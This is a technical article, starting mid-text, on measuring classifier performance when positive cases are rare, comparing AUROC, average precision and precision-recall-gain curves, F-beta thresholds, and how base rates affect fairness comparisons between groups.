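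| Score of newly flagged case | TP | FP | FN | Recall gain | Precision gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

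A negative case moves the curve straight down, and a positive case moves it to the right. AUPRG is the area for recall gains from 0 to 1, which here consists of three strips:

- From 0 to 0.33, precision gain is 1, so the area is 0.333.
- From 0.33 to 0.78, precision gain rises from 0.67 to 0.78. The width is 0.444 and the average height 0.722, so the area is 0.321.
- From 0.78 to 1, precision gain rises from 0.33 to 0.50. The width is 0.222 and the average height 0.417, so the area is 0.093.

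AUPRG is the sum, 0.747. It is on a different scale from the average precision of 0.830. Random scores have an AUPRG of about 0 at any base rate, but their average precision here would be about 0.4.

### Straight lines in the new plot

The strips have straight upper edges because linear interpolation is correct on this plot. Precision gain depends on FP/TP and recall gain on FN/TP. When a user chooses between two thresholds at random, each ratio becomes a weighted average of its values at the two thresholds, with weights proportional to the true positives that each threshold contributes. The weights are the same for both ratios, so the result lies on the line between the two points.

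For example, choosing between thresholds of 0.55 and 0.25 by coin toss gives 3.5 true positives, 2 false positives and 0.5 false negatives on average. Recall gain is then 0.90 and precision gain is 0.62. The two thresholds have their own points at (0.78, 0.78) and (1, 0.50). The new point lies four sevenths of the way from the first to the second, because the lower threshold contributes 4 of their combined 7 true positives.

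Points with the same F-beta also form a straight line. Rescaling F-beta in the same way as precision and recall gives the F-beta gain, FGβ, and

precision gain + β² × recall gain = (1 + β²) × FGβ.

The F1 gain is the plain average of precision gain and recall gain. At a threshold of 0.55 it is 0.78, and at 0.25 it is (0.50 + 1)/2 = 0.75. Flagging everyone gives a recall gain of 1 and a precision gain of 0, so the F1 gain of that policy is 0.5 whatever the base rate. A model has a higher F1 than that policy at any threshold whose point lies above the diagonal from the top left corner to the bottom right.

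Flach and Kull also recommend averaging F1 gains instead of F1 scores, for instance across cross-validation splits. If two test sets with the same base rate have F1 scores of 0.2 and 0.8, averaging their gains and converting the result back to an F1 score gives 0.32, compared with an arithmetic mean of 0.5.

### Finding the best threshold for each F-beta

Lines of equal F-beta have a slope of −β², so the evaluator can read the best threshold for each β from the curve's convex hull. For the ten cases, the hull joins three points in the plotted range, which correspond to the thresholds in the F-beta table. Its slope is −0.5 between the thresholds of 0.75 and 0.55, and −1.25 between 0.55 and 0.25. The best threshold is therefore 0.75 when β² is below 0.5, 0.55 when β² is between 0.5 and 1.25, and 0.25 when β² is above 1.25. F1 has a β² of 1, so its best threshold is 0.55, as in the table.

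Flach and Kull convert each slope into a score between 0 and 1, d = 1/(1 + β²), and call the result calibration for F-beta. The two slopes above give scores of 0.67 and 0.44. These scores show how strongly a user must favour precision over recall before it is better to leave a case unflagged; they are not risks. Flach and Kull note that no general formula converts calibrated risks into such scores, so a model needs a separate correction for each purpose.

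Earlier researchers proved that, for calibrated risks, the best risk threshold for F1 is half of the best F1 that the model can reach. The ten cases have a best F1 of 0.75, which implies a threshold of 0.375. Isotonic regression gave the top four cases risks of at least 1/2 and the next three a risk of 1/3, so this threshold flags the same four cases. Choosing a threshold by F1 differs from choosing it by harms and benefits, because a model that discriminates better has a higher best F1 and so a higher threshold, even if the harm of a needless treatment has not changed.

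### AUPRG as an average F1 gain

AUPRG is related to the average F1 gain in much the same way as AUROC is related to average accuracy. Let y₀ be the precision gain where recall gain is 0. Flach and Kull prove that

E[F1 gain] = (AUPRG/2 + 1/4 − π(1 − y₀²)/4) / (1 − π(1 − y₀)).

If y₀ is 1, as it is for the ten cases, the expected F1 gain is AUPRG/2 + 1/4. This gives 0.623, which corresponds to an F1 of 0.64. That is better than flagging everyone (0.57) but worse than using the best threshold (0.75).

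The formula assumes that users spread their thresholds in a particular way. They must be equally likely to choose any value of

Δ = recall gain/π − precision gain/(1 − π),

which rises as the threshold falls. When positive cases are rare, this is nearly the same as choosing every recall gain with equal probability. The assumption makes the algebra work, but Flach and Kull do not argue that real users behave like this, and for rare outcomes it would be strange if they did. At a base rate of 1%, a recall gain of 0.5 corresponds to a recall of only 2%. About half of the users would be content to find between 1% and 2% of the positive cases.

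### AUPRG as a weighted average over recall

A second formula makes this emphasis on low recall explicit. Writing FP and TP in terms of the false and true positive rates makes the base rate cancel in the formula for precision gain:

precision gain = 1 − π/(1 − π) × ((1 − π)·FPR)/(π·TPR) = 1 − FPR/TPR.

Williams derives the same result. At a threshold of 0.55, for example, TPR/FPR is 4.5 and precision gain is 1 − 1/4.5 = 0.78. Because precision gain depends only on this ratio, it doesn't change with the base rate as long as the true and false positive rates stay the same.

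Recall gain still depends on the base rate. If t stands for recall, then

recall gain = 1 − π/(1 − π) × (1/t − 1).

It is 0 when t = π and 1 when t = 1. A small step in recall, dt, raises it by (π/(1 − π))/t² × dt. Replacing recall gain with recall in the definition of the area gives

AUPRG = ∫ from π to 1 of (1 − FPR(t)/t) × (π/(1 − π))/t² dt,

where FPR(t) is the false positive rate at the threshold with recall t. The weights add up to 1, so AUPRG is a weighted average of 1 − FPR/TPR. AUROC can take a similar form, as the average of 1 − FPR(t) over all recalls from 0 to 1, each with the same weight.

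The factor 1/t² puts most of the weight on the lowest recalls in the range. Half of the weight lies between recalls of π and 2π/(1 + π).

| Base rate | Recalls with half the weight | Weight of all recalls above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 to 0.67 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.10 to 0.18 | 11% |
| 0.01 | 0.010 to 0.020 | 1% |
| 0.001 | 0.001 to 0.002 | 0.1% |

AUPRG has a fixed chance level but still depends on the base rate, so two groups with the same ROC curve can have different AUPRG values.

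### How often AUPR and AUPRG disagree

Flach and Kull compared the measures on OpenML, a public platform where researchers share data sets and their models' predictions. For each of 886 classification tasks, based on 426 data sets, they chose 30 models at random and ranked them by AUPR, AUPRG and AUROC. They always treated the less common class as positive.

| Measures compared | Different best model | Different top three | Average correlation of ranks |
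|---|---|---|---|
| AUPR and AUPRG | 24% of tasks | 58% | 0.95 |
| AUPR and AUROC | 29% | 65% | 0.95 |
| AUPRG and AUROC | 22% | 57% | 0.96 |

AUPRG agreed slightly more often with AUROC than with AUPR, even though it is built from precision and recall. The experiment shows that the choice of measure can change which model ranks first. With 30 models per task, several will often be nearly tied, and small differences in how the measures treat the same errors are enough to reorder them. The experiment does not show which measure picks the better model, because Flach and Kull did not check whether the models with the highest AUPRG performed better on new data.

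The OpenML data also provide little evidence about rare outcomes. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (Siblini, Fréry and colleagues, 2019) used a similar sample of 614 OpenML data sets, more than 90% of which had a base rate above 0.2. The lowest average rank correlation between any two of its measures was 0.81, but many of the correlations were much lower on the four data sets with a base rate below 1%. Four data sets are too few for a precise estimate, but the weight formula gives good reason to expect the measures to disagree more when positive cases are rare.

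Flach and Kull examined one reversal in detail, on a data set about white clover:

| Model | AUPR | AUPRG |
|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 0.724 | 0.714 |
| Logistic regression | 0.773 | 0.687 |

AdaBoost, a method that combines many simple classifiers, did poorly among the highest-scoring cases. This lowered its AUPR, but AUPRG leaves out that part of the curve because recall gain is negative there. The omission suits a user who wants a high F1, since no threshold in that region gives a higher F1 than flagging everyone. But a user who can follow up only the few highest-scoring cases would care most about the part that AUPRG omits.

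In their reply to the paper's reviewers, Flach and Kull reported another case in which AUPR and AUPRG ranked two models in opposite orders. A nearest-neighbour model had the higher AUPR (0.911, compared with 0.862 for logistic regression), but logistic regression had the higher AUPRG (0.865 compared with 0.837) and the higher AUROC (0.935 compared with 0.870).

### When the area is undefined

AUPRG may not exist for a small test set. Sutariya and Petersen found this problem while writing their toolbox for comparing groups. The area starts at a recall gain of 0, where recall equals the base rate, so the curve needs a point there or points on both sides of it. If the highest-scoring case is positive, the first point has a recall of 1 divided by the number of positive cases, or more if several positive cases share the top score. When that recall is higher than the base rate, the curve has no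 point to the left of 0 to interpolate from.

With P positive cases among N and no ties, the first recall is 1/P and the base rate is P/N, so the first recall is at or below the base rate only if P² is at least N. A test set of 10,000 cases therefore needs at least 100 positive cases, and one of 1,000 needs at least 32. The ten-case set has 4 positive cases and just meets the condition, because 4² = 16. With ten copies of each negative case, it would contain 64 cases and fail the condition, and the curve would start at a recall gain of 0.8.

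The problem arises when the model correctly gives its highest score to a positive case. If the highest-scoring case is negative, the curve starts at a recall of 0 and the evaluator can interpolate. Both gains are infinitely negative at that point, so the evaluator has to interpolate the counts of true and false positives first and then calculate the gains.

Assuming that precision gain stays at 1 to the left of the first point would give the enlarged ten-case set an AUPRG of 0.975, of which 0.8 would come from the assumption. Sutariya and Petersen instead offer a partial AUPRG, the area between a user-chosen minimum recall gain and 1. For the original ten cases and a minimum of 1/3, the partial area is 0.321 + 0.093 = 0.414. The largest possible area is 2/3, so the average precision gain in this range is 0.414 / (2/3) = 0.62. As with partial AUROC, different choices of minimum can favour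 different models, so the evaluator should fix the minimum before seeing the results.

### Very negative values

AUPRG can also fall far below 0. Precision gain is 1 − FPR/TPR, so it is very negative at low recall when many negative cases outrank nearly all the positive ones, and AUPRG gives low recall the most weight. The worst possible ranking has an AUPRG of −(1 − π)/(2π), which is −0.5 at a base rate of 0.5 and −49.5 at a base rate of 0.01, and decreases without bound as the base rate approaches 0.

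Arens, van Tiel and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, found such values when they compared models that predict where 5,771 plant species grow. For a random forest, which averages many decision trees, the median AUPRG across species was 0.87. The lowest 1% had values of −2.8 or less, and the worst species had −71.6. That one species lowers the mean by more than 0.01, so Arens and colleagues report medians.

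A ranking can be better than chance overall even when its AUPRG is very negative, as it is for the species they describe as scoring far below the random baseline. Suppose a species grows in 0.1% of the surveyed places. If a model scored 14.5% of the places without the species above every place where it grows, and ranked everything else perfectly, AUPRG would be −71.6 and AUROC 0.855.

In Arens and colleagues' comparison, the random forest led more clearly on AUPRG than on AUROC. Its median AUPRG was 0.869, compared with 0.854 for the best deep-learning model, while the mean AUROCs were 0.859 and 0.858. Some of this contrast may come from comparing medians with means, since a median is unaffected by how badly a model does on its worst species.

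A simple ROC curve shows how strongly the base rate can affect AUPRG. Suppose that a model's rates follow

FPR = 0.02 + 0.98 × TPR⁴.

In this model, 2% of the negative cases score higher than every positive case. AUROC is 1 − (0.02 + 0.98/5) = 0.784 at every base rate. Putting the curve into the weight formula gives

AUPRG = 1 − (1 + π)(0.01/π + 0.49π).

| Base rate | AUROC | AUPRG | AUPRG with negative precision gains set to 0 |
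|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.784 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.784 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 0.01 | 0.784 | −0.015 | 0.24 |
| 0.001 | 0.784 | −9.0 | 0.02 |

As the base rate decreases, AUPRG first rises because the average includes lower recalls, where the model's false positive rate is low. Below a base rate of about 0.13, AUPRG falls because more weight goes to recalls at which the 2% of negative cases that score high outnumber the positive cases found.

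This model, with an AUPRG of −9.0, is worse than useless at some thresholds but useful at others. At a base rate of 0.001, half the weight in AUPRG falls on recalls between 0.1% and 0.2%, where the model's false positive rate is at least ten times its true positive rate. At a lower threshold, where recall is 29%, the false positive rate is 2.7% and precision is 1.1%. Most alarms are still false, but the flagged people have nearly eleven times the average risk, and the precision gain is 0.91. Recalls above 10% get less than 1% of the weight in total, so the model's performance there hardly affects AUPRG.

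Evaluators also have to say how they treat negative gains, as the last column of the table shows. Flach and Kull define the curve within the unit square and ignore negative gains, yet they report that some of the OpenML models had an AUPRG below 0. This is possible only if the area includes negative precision gains. Setting those gains to 0 prevents extreme values, but it also hides how much worse than chance a model is at low recalls.

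Siblini and colleagues consider AUPRG "hardly usable" when positive cases are extremely rare, because almost all gains are then close to 1. Their fraud detection example has a base rate of 0.003. At that base rate, a recall of 0.5 becomes a recall gain of 0.997, and a precision of 0.1, with nine false alarms for every correct one, becomes a precision gain of 0.97. The points for all the thresholds that a fraud team might use therefore fall in one corner of the plot.

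Siblini and colleagues propose calculating both gains as if the base rate were a fixed reference value, π₀. Precision gain stays the same, because it depends only on the true and false positive rates, but the area now covers recalls from π₀ to 1. With a π₀ of 0.1, the model in the table would have an AUPRG of 0.84 at every base rate. They warn that the choice of π₀ can change which model ranks best, since it determines how much a false positive counts relative to a true positive.

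## Choosing a discrimination measure when positives are rare

The choice between AUROC and AUPR depends on how people will use the scores. A low base rate alone does not make AUPR the better measure, although many researchers advise using it when positive cases are rare. Their advice is partly right, because people who follow up alarms need to know what share of the alarms are correct.

### The advice and its best case

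*The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) illustrates its claim with two sets of 20 cases, one with 10 positives and the other with 5. A classifier has a true positive rate of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.4 on both sets, so it occupies the same point on the ROC plot. On the first set, it gives 6 true positives and 4 false positives, for a precision of 0.6. On the second, it gives 3 true positives and 6 false positives, and precision falls to 0.33. A reader who sees only the ROC plot could easily miss this drop in precision.

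This is a good argument for showing precision to anyone who will act on the alarms. It does not show that the area under the precision-recall curve is better for choosing between models, since the base rate would be the same for both models.

Advice against using AUROC when positives are rare is still common. Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, warn that AUROC can be deceptive because a low false positive rate can still mean many false positives when there are many negative cases. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects AUROC for the same reason, and *VAE-Inf* (2026) cites Saito and Rehmsmeier in favour of AUPR. *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* (2025) selected the classifier with the highest AUPR on validation data for the final test.

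Other papers give the opposite advice. *Predicting enhancer-promoter interactions using a stacking-based ensemble strategy* calls AUROC particularly suitable for imbalanced data because the ROC curve hardly depends on the proportions of positive and negative cases. *Graph Neural Networks in Multi-Omics Cancer Research* (2025) recommends AUROC for imbalanced data and, a few lines later, AUPR for rare positives.

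Some of the confusion comes from comparing AUROC and AUPR directly, although they have different chance levels. Abreu, Paixão and colleagues (2025), in *CODE-II*, trained a neural network to recognise 66 findings in electrocardiograms. Averaged over the findings, its AUROC was 0.978 and its AUPR 0.561. Because the chance levels differ, this gap does not mean that AUROC is inflated. For one rare rhythm disorder, present in 0.3% of the test recordings, the AUPR was only 0.074. This is about 25 times the chance level, which equals the prevalence, but most alarms would still be false.

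### Both areas as averages of false positive rates

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, examine the advice mathematically. Their first theorem writes both areas in the same form. Set the threshold at the score of each positive case in turn, and note the false positive rate and the share of all cases flagged. Then

AUROC = 1 − mean(FPR)

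AUPR = 1 − (1 − π) × mean(FPR / share flagged),

where both means are over the positive cases. The second formula follows from the definition of precision, because (1 − π)·FPR / (share flagged) is the share of flagged cases that are negative.

In the ten-case test set, the false positive rates at the four positive cases are 0, 0, 1/6 and 1/2. Their mean is 1/6, so AUROC is 0.833. The shares of cases flagged at the same points are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7. Dividing each false positive rate by its share gives 0, 0, 0.417 and 0.714, with a mean of 0.283. AUPR is therefore 1 − 0.6 × 0.283 = 0.830, the same as the average precision calculated earlier.

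AUPR differs from AUROC only in the factor 1 − π, which is the same for every model on a given test set, and in the division by the share of cases flagged. This share is small at the top of the list, so AUPR penalises false positives there more heavily. The theorem also shows that both measures are averages over the positive cases, which undermines the common claim that only AUPR concentrates on them.

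### Which corrections each measure rewards

The second theorem concerns the smallest possible improvement to a ranking. McDermott and colleagues define a mistake as a negative case ranked immediately above a positive one, and they correct it by swapping the two scores. According to the theorem, correcting any mistake raises AUROC by the same amount, but correcting a mistake at higher scores raises AUPR more.

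The ten-case set has two such mistakes. The negative case at 0.7 ranks just above the positive case at 0.6, and the negative case at 0.4 ranks just above the positive case at 0.3. The table shows how much each measure gains from correcting one of them.

| Correction | AUROC | AUPR | AUPRG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the cases at 0.7 and 0.6 | +0.042 | +0.063 | +0.123 |
| Swap the cases at 0.4 and 0.3 | +0.042 | +0.024 | +0.043 |

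Either swap puts one more of the 24 pairs in the right order, so AUROC rises by 1/24. The first swap raises precision at the third positive case from 3/4 to 1, and the second raises precision at the fourth from 4/7 to 4/6. The first swap therefore raises AUPR more than twice as much as the second.

In general, if the positive case has rank r from the top and there are P positive cases in total, the gain in AUPR is

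precision at that case / (P × (r − 1)).

The gain usually shrinks down the list, because r rises and precision tends to fall, but the theorem does not hold for every list. Suppose ten cases are ranked, from the top, as four negatives, four positives, one negative and one positive. Correcting the upper mistake by swapping the fourth and fifth cases raises precision at the positive case from 1/5 to 1/4, a gain of 0.050. Correcting the lower one by swapping the last two cases raises it from 5/10 to 5/9, a gain of 0.056. The proof omits the change that a swap makes to the share flagged at the positive case. Such exceptions require precision to rise further down the list, which is unusual for a reasonably good model, so the theorem is still a useful rule of thumb.

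### How AUPR can favour one group

The third theorem applies this to a population with two groups. If the model is calibrated for the group with the lower base rate, few people in that group have high scores. Most mistakes near the top of the list then involve members of the other group, and correcting these mistakes raises AUPR the most.

For example, suppose the higher-rate group has a mistake at rank 20, where precision is 0.5, and the lower-rate group has one at rank 200, where precision is 0.2. Correcting either mistake raises AUROC by the same amount, but by the formula above, correcting the first raises AUPR 26 times as much as correcting the second.

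McDermott and colleagues prove that as the lower base rate approaches zero, the most rewarding correction is almost certain to involve two members of the higher-rate group. But the proof keeps the number of cases fixed, so in the limit the lower-rate group has no positive cases, and no measure could reward a better ranking within it. The theorem therefore provides little information about how strong the effect is when base rates differ moderately, which has to be measured by experiment.

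Their simulation used two groups of equal size with base rates of 5% and 1%, and a starting AUROC of about 0.85. They improved the ranking in two ways:

- They corrected one mistake at a time for 50 steps, with 200 people in each group. To raise AUROC they picked a mistake at random, and to raise AUPR they picked the one with the highest score.
- They moved cases at random by up to three places, tried several such rearrangements and kept the best one. They did this 25 times, with 100 people in each group.

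Across 20 simulated data sets, selecting for AUROC improved the ranking within both groups about equally. Selecting for AUPR favoured the group with the higher base rate, and in the second procedure the other group's AUROC fell.

The direction of the effect is convincing, but its size is a poor guide to real models. At a base rate of 1%, a group of 200 has about two positive cases and a group of 100 has about one, so each group's AUROC depends on the rank of one or two people. The first procedure also assumes the second theorem, because it always corrects the highest mistake without checking which correction would raise AUPR most.

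McDermott and colleagues then trained XGBoost models, which combine many decision trees, on four real data sets and compared groups by sex and by race.

| Data set | Outcome | Base rates by sex | Base rates by race |
|---|---|---|---|
| adult | Income above $50,000 | 30.1% and 10.7% | 24.6% and 12.2% |
| compas | Reoffending within two years | 52.0% and 39.4% | 55.4% and 42.3% |
| lsac | Passing the bar exam | 96.0% and 95.0% | 96.5% and 77.2% |
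| mimic | Death in hospital | 12.5% and 11.9% | 13.9% and 9.3% |

They varied the models' settings and the weight given to each group in training. They then measured how strongly overall AUPR and overall AUROC each correlated with the difference in AUROC between the groups (the higher-rate group's minus the lower-rate group's). If AUPR favours the higher-rate group, it should correlate more strongly with this difference than overall AUROC does.

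AUPR favoured the group with the higher base rate more than AUROC did when the base rates were further apart, but the results were mixed when the rates were close. Across the eight comparisons, the ratio of the base rates had a rank correlation of 0.905 with how much more AUPR favoured that group than AUROC did (p = 0.002).

The experiment made only eight comparisons, two from each of four data sets, and the two from each data set are not independent. Most of the outcomes were not rare, and in lsac a large majority of cases were positive. The experiment supports the claim that AUPR can favour a group with a higher base rate, but McDermott and colleagues call the effect mild. The largest ratio of base rates was 2.8, compared with 5 in the simulation.

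### How the advice spread, and the replies

McDermott and colleagues also searched more than 1.5 million papers, using language models for part of the screening. They found 424 that claim AUPR is better than AUROC for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim. The most common citation was Davis and Goadrich's 2006 paper, which argues that precision-recall curves can be more informative but does not claim that the area under them is a better way to compare models.

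In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (2024), Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues trace the advice to the same paper and largely agree with McDermott and colleagues. They simulated three models on 10,000 cases, of which 1%, 10% or 50% were positive. As expected, only AUPR changed with the base rate. It still did after they subtracted the base rate from it, divided it by the base rate, or rescaled it between the base rate and 1.

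But they also show when AUROC can mislead. Their simulation drew the extra negative cases from the same score distribution as the others. If the extra cases are all easy, AUROC rises. Adding 54 negative cases that score below all others in the ten-case set would leave 4 of 240 pairs in the wrong order and raise AUROC from 0.833 to 0.983, while AUPR would stay at 0.830. Richardson and colleagues reply that AUROC should rise because the task has become easier. That is true of the task as a whole, but a user who follows up only the top few cases gains nothing from the easy negatives, which is a better reason to use AUPR than the low base rate itself.

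Another argument for AUPR is that two models with the same AUROC, like C and D earlier, can differ greatly at the top of the list. Richardson and colleagues repeat a simulation by Saito and Rehmsmeier with two such models, here called E and L. Model E gives its highest scores almost only to positive cases but also gives many positive cases low scores. Model L gives few positive cases low scores but mixes many negatives in at the top. Their ROC curves are

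E: TPR = FPR^(1/4)

L: TPR = 1 − (1 − FPR)⁴.

At a base rate of 1%, the measures compare as follows.

| Measure | Model E | Model L |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| AUPR | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| AUPRG | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Average true positive rate for false positive rates up to 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| False positive rate when the true positive rate is 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.44 |

AUPR detects E's advantage at the top. Richardson and colleagues point out that a partial AUROC detects it too, and does not change with the base rate. They recommend the area up to a false positive rate of 0.1 and give the example of a researcher who can test 100 of 100,000 antibodies. That limit is far too high for this researcher, because if nearly all the antibodies are negative, a false positive rate of 0.1 means about 10,000 false positives. The limit would have to be about 0.001.

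AUPRG does not settle the dispute. It has a fixed chance level, but when positive cases are rare it gives most of the weight to the lowest recalls, so it also ranks E higher. In the ten-case set, it favours the upper correction slightly more strongly than AUPR does. It may therefore also favour groups with higher base rates, but McDermott and colleagues leave that question to future work.

### Choosing by purpose

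McDermott and colleagues recommend choosing the measure based on how the model will be used. This is good advice for choosing between AUROC and AUPR, but a more direct measure is often available. Suppose models E and L score 10,000 people, of whom 100 are positive.

**Comparing models with no known use.** McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC because there is no reason to value one correction above another. Weighting all corrections equally is still a choice, and it hides the difference between E and L. The evaluator should also plot the two ROC curves and check whether they cross.

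**Filling a fixed number of places.** If a programme has 200 places, the simplest measure is the number of positive cases among the 200 highest scores. E finds about 36 and L about 8. AUPR also ranks E above L, but it counts parts of the list that the programme will never reach. McDermott and colleagues prefer AUROC when several groups should benefit from the places, because AUPR may favour one of them. But AUROC rates E and L equally, although E reaches more than four times as many people in need. Counting the positive cases who get a place in each group would show both how many people in need the programme reaches and whether each group benefits.

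In screening where missed cases do serious harm, the threshold has to be low, so mistakes near the bottom of the list matter most. AUPR gives these mistakes the least weight. AUROC is better, but it weights all mistakes equally. Comparing false positives at the required recall is more informative. To find 90 of the 100 positive cases, E produces about 6,500 false positives and L about 4,300, so L is the better model here.

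AUPR suits tasks where false positives are costly, only the most promising candidates matter, and fairness between groups is not a concern, such as choosing molecules for expensive laboratory tests. Van Calster and colleagues object to using it for medical models because it mixes discrimination with usefulness. It ignores true negatives, so using it implies an unstated judgement about how harmful each kind of error is. If doctors can state that judgement, net benefit takes it into account explicitly.

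### When a figure at one threshold is better

Once users know roughly how they will set the threshold, performance at that threshold is more informative than any area under a curve. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example, the RARE25 challenge, in which teams had to detect early cancerous changes in images of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that raises the risk of oesophageal cancer. Eleven teams completed the final test.

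The organisers reported AUROC, AUPR and precision at 90% recall. Their test set had 3,232 images with cancerous changes and 23,176 without, a base rate of 12%. To imitate routine check-ups, they drew 1,000 samples, each with one positive image for every 100 negative ones, and reported the median of each measure.

The resampling greatly affects precision. A model with a false positive rate of 5% at 90% recall would have 72% precision on the test set as collected, but only 15% with 100 negative images for each positive one. Jaspers and colleagues report that precision remained low for most entries even though several discriminated well overall. They cite McDermott and colleagues for the view that neither AUROC nor AUPR is always preferable.

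A small weakness of the method is that every sample contained all the negative images, so the confidence intervals leave out the uncertainty from having only one set of negatives.

Fixing the recall in advance also stops it from falling as the outcome becomes rarer, which can happen when the threshold is chosen to maximise a score such as F-beta. In *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems*, Holzmann and Klar (2024) lowered the base rate from 30% to 1% in simulated data, keeping the distributions of features the same within the positive and the negative cases. The recall at the threshold with the best F1.5 fell from 0.87 to 0.43, and for F0.5 from 0.61 to 0.18. A rarer outcome can justify flagging fewer cases, but these drops followed from the formula for F-beta and not from a judgement about harm to patients.

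A fixed recall has the same drawback as the limits of a partial AUROC, because it can imply very different risk thresholds for different models. At 90% recall and a base rate of 1%, finding one more positive case means about 290 more false positives with model E and about 140 with model L. If doctors would accept only 100, both thresholds are too low, and they should compare the models by net benefit at a risk threshold of about 1%.

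## Comparing groups with different base rates

A model that gives every person in two groups exactly the right risk can still have an AUROC of 0.83 for one group and 0.69 for the other. Many evaluators would conclude from this gap that the model works less well for the second group, but the gap by itself doesn't show that.

Petersen and colleagues give the usual argument for comparing groups by AUROC. They want a measure that changes little with the base rate, and they consider AUROC "largely independent of group base rates". When positive cases are rare, they use AUPRG instead. Sutariya and Petersen omit "largely" and call AUROC "base rate-independent". *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) also classes accuracy as dependent on prevalence and AUROC as independent of it. Fong, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness for AUC via Feature Augmentation*,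 treat a difference in AUROC between groups as bias and propose acquiring more data about the group with the lower AUROC.

### When AUROC ignores the base rate

As in the earlier example with ten copies of each negative case, AUROC is the same in two groups with different base rates if positive cases have the same score distribution in both groups and negative cases also have the same score distribution in both groups. In a footnote, Fong and colleagues describe a condition of this kind, in which the base rate changes but the features of positive and negative cases do not.

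A model that is calibrated by group cannot meet this condition when the base rates differ. By Bayes' theorem, calibration within a group with base rate π requires

(share of positives with score r) / (share of negatives with score r) = r/(1 − r) × (1 − π)/π.

A calibrated score of r = 0.2 corresponds to odds, r/(1 − r), of 1/4. In a group with a base rate of 0.5, positive cases must get this score a quarter as often as negative cases. In a group with a base rate of 0.1, positive cases must get it 2.25 times as often as negative cases. The score distributions for positive and negative cases therefore cannot both be the same across the two groups, unless the model is perfect and every score is 0 or 1.

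Petersen and colleagues use this conflict to argue against separation, the requirement that the distributions be the same. But the conflict also means that AUROC isn't guaranteed to be the same in groups with different base rates.

AUROC can be the same in groups with different base rates, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose two groups have base rates of 0.5 and 0.1 for a disease, and in both, a medical test is positive for 80% of people with the disease and 10% of people without it. Calibrated scores for a positive and a negative result are 0.89 and 0.18 in the first group, and 0.47 and 0.02 in the second. AUROC is 0.85 in both groups.

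*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) calls this situation label shift, meaning that the groups have different base rates but people with the same outcome have the same mix of features in both. It contrasts this with covariate shift, in which people with the same features have the same risk in both groups, but the groups have different mixes of features. The 60-year-olds from earlier, whose risk of a heart attack or stroke is 18% if they smoke and 8% if they don't, are an example of covariate shift when one group has more smokers than the other. A model that gives smokers a score of 0.18 and non-smokers a score of 0.08 is right for everyone, however many of them smoke.

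| Share who smoke | Base rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| 50% | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.17 | 0.53 |

AUROC is lowest in the last population because most people there have the same risk, which leaves little for any model to separate.

Pfohl and colleagues studied several such patterns and found that none guarantees equal performance across groups on every measure, even for the best possible model. They conclude that equal performance is an unreliable sign of fairness, even when the data represent each group accurately.

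### A formula for the AUROC of a calibrated model

We can derive the exact relation between a calibrated model's AUROC and the spread of its scores by drawing two members of a group at random. Let h be the higher of their scores and l the lower. The pair is correctly ordered if only the higher-scoring person has the outcome, which has probability h(1 − l). It is wrongly ordered if only the lower-scoring person has the outcome, which has probability l(1 − h). The difference between these probabilities is h − l.

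The chance that exactly one of two random members is positive is 2π(1 − π). Dividing the average of h − l by this number gives the share of correctly ordered pairs minus the share of wrongly ordered ones, which is 2·AUROC − 1. Therefore

AUROC = 1/2 + E|r₁ − r₂| / (4π(1 − π)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of two random members. If the model knows every true risk, they are also the true risks.

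*Model Selection with Gini Indices under Auto-Calibration* (Wüthrich, 2022) proves an equivalent result for the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. For a calibrated model, 2·AUROC − 1 is the Gini index of the risk scores divided by 1 − π, so AUROC measures how unequally the model distributes risk within a group. Wüthrich also proves that, among calibrated models with the same features, only the one that gives each person their true risk reaches the highest possible AUROC. This is a good reason to compare calibrated models by AUROC within one group, but the highest possible AUROC can differ between groups.

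The table shows this maximum for three groups whose true risks are spread evenly over a range.

| Range of true risks | Base rate | AUROC if the model knows every true risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.57 |
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.69 |

The first two groups have the same base rate, so the 0.26 gap in AUROC between them comes entirely from case mix, the spread of true risks within each group. The last two groups have equally wide ranges of true risk, but the one with the lower base rate has the higher AUROC, because a difference of 0.1 in risk between two people affects AUROC more when the average risk is 0.1 than when it is 0.5.

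Stern (2021), in *Interpretation of the Area Under the ROC Curve for Risk Prediction Models*, derives the same values for evenly spread risks and gives a more extreme example, in which AUROC is 0.668 for risks between 0 and 0.02 but only 0.507 for risks between 0.49 and 0.51. Stern contrasts risk models with diagnostic tests, whose results among the sick and the healthy need not change with disease prevalence. Stern suggests reading a risk model's AUROC as a measure of how widely risk varies in the population.

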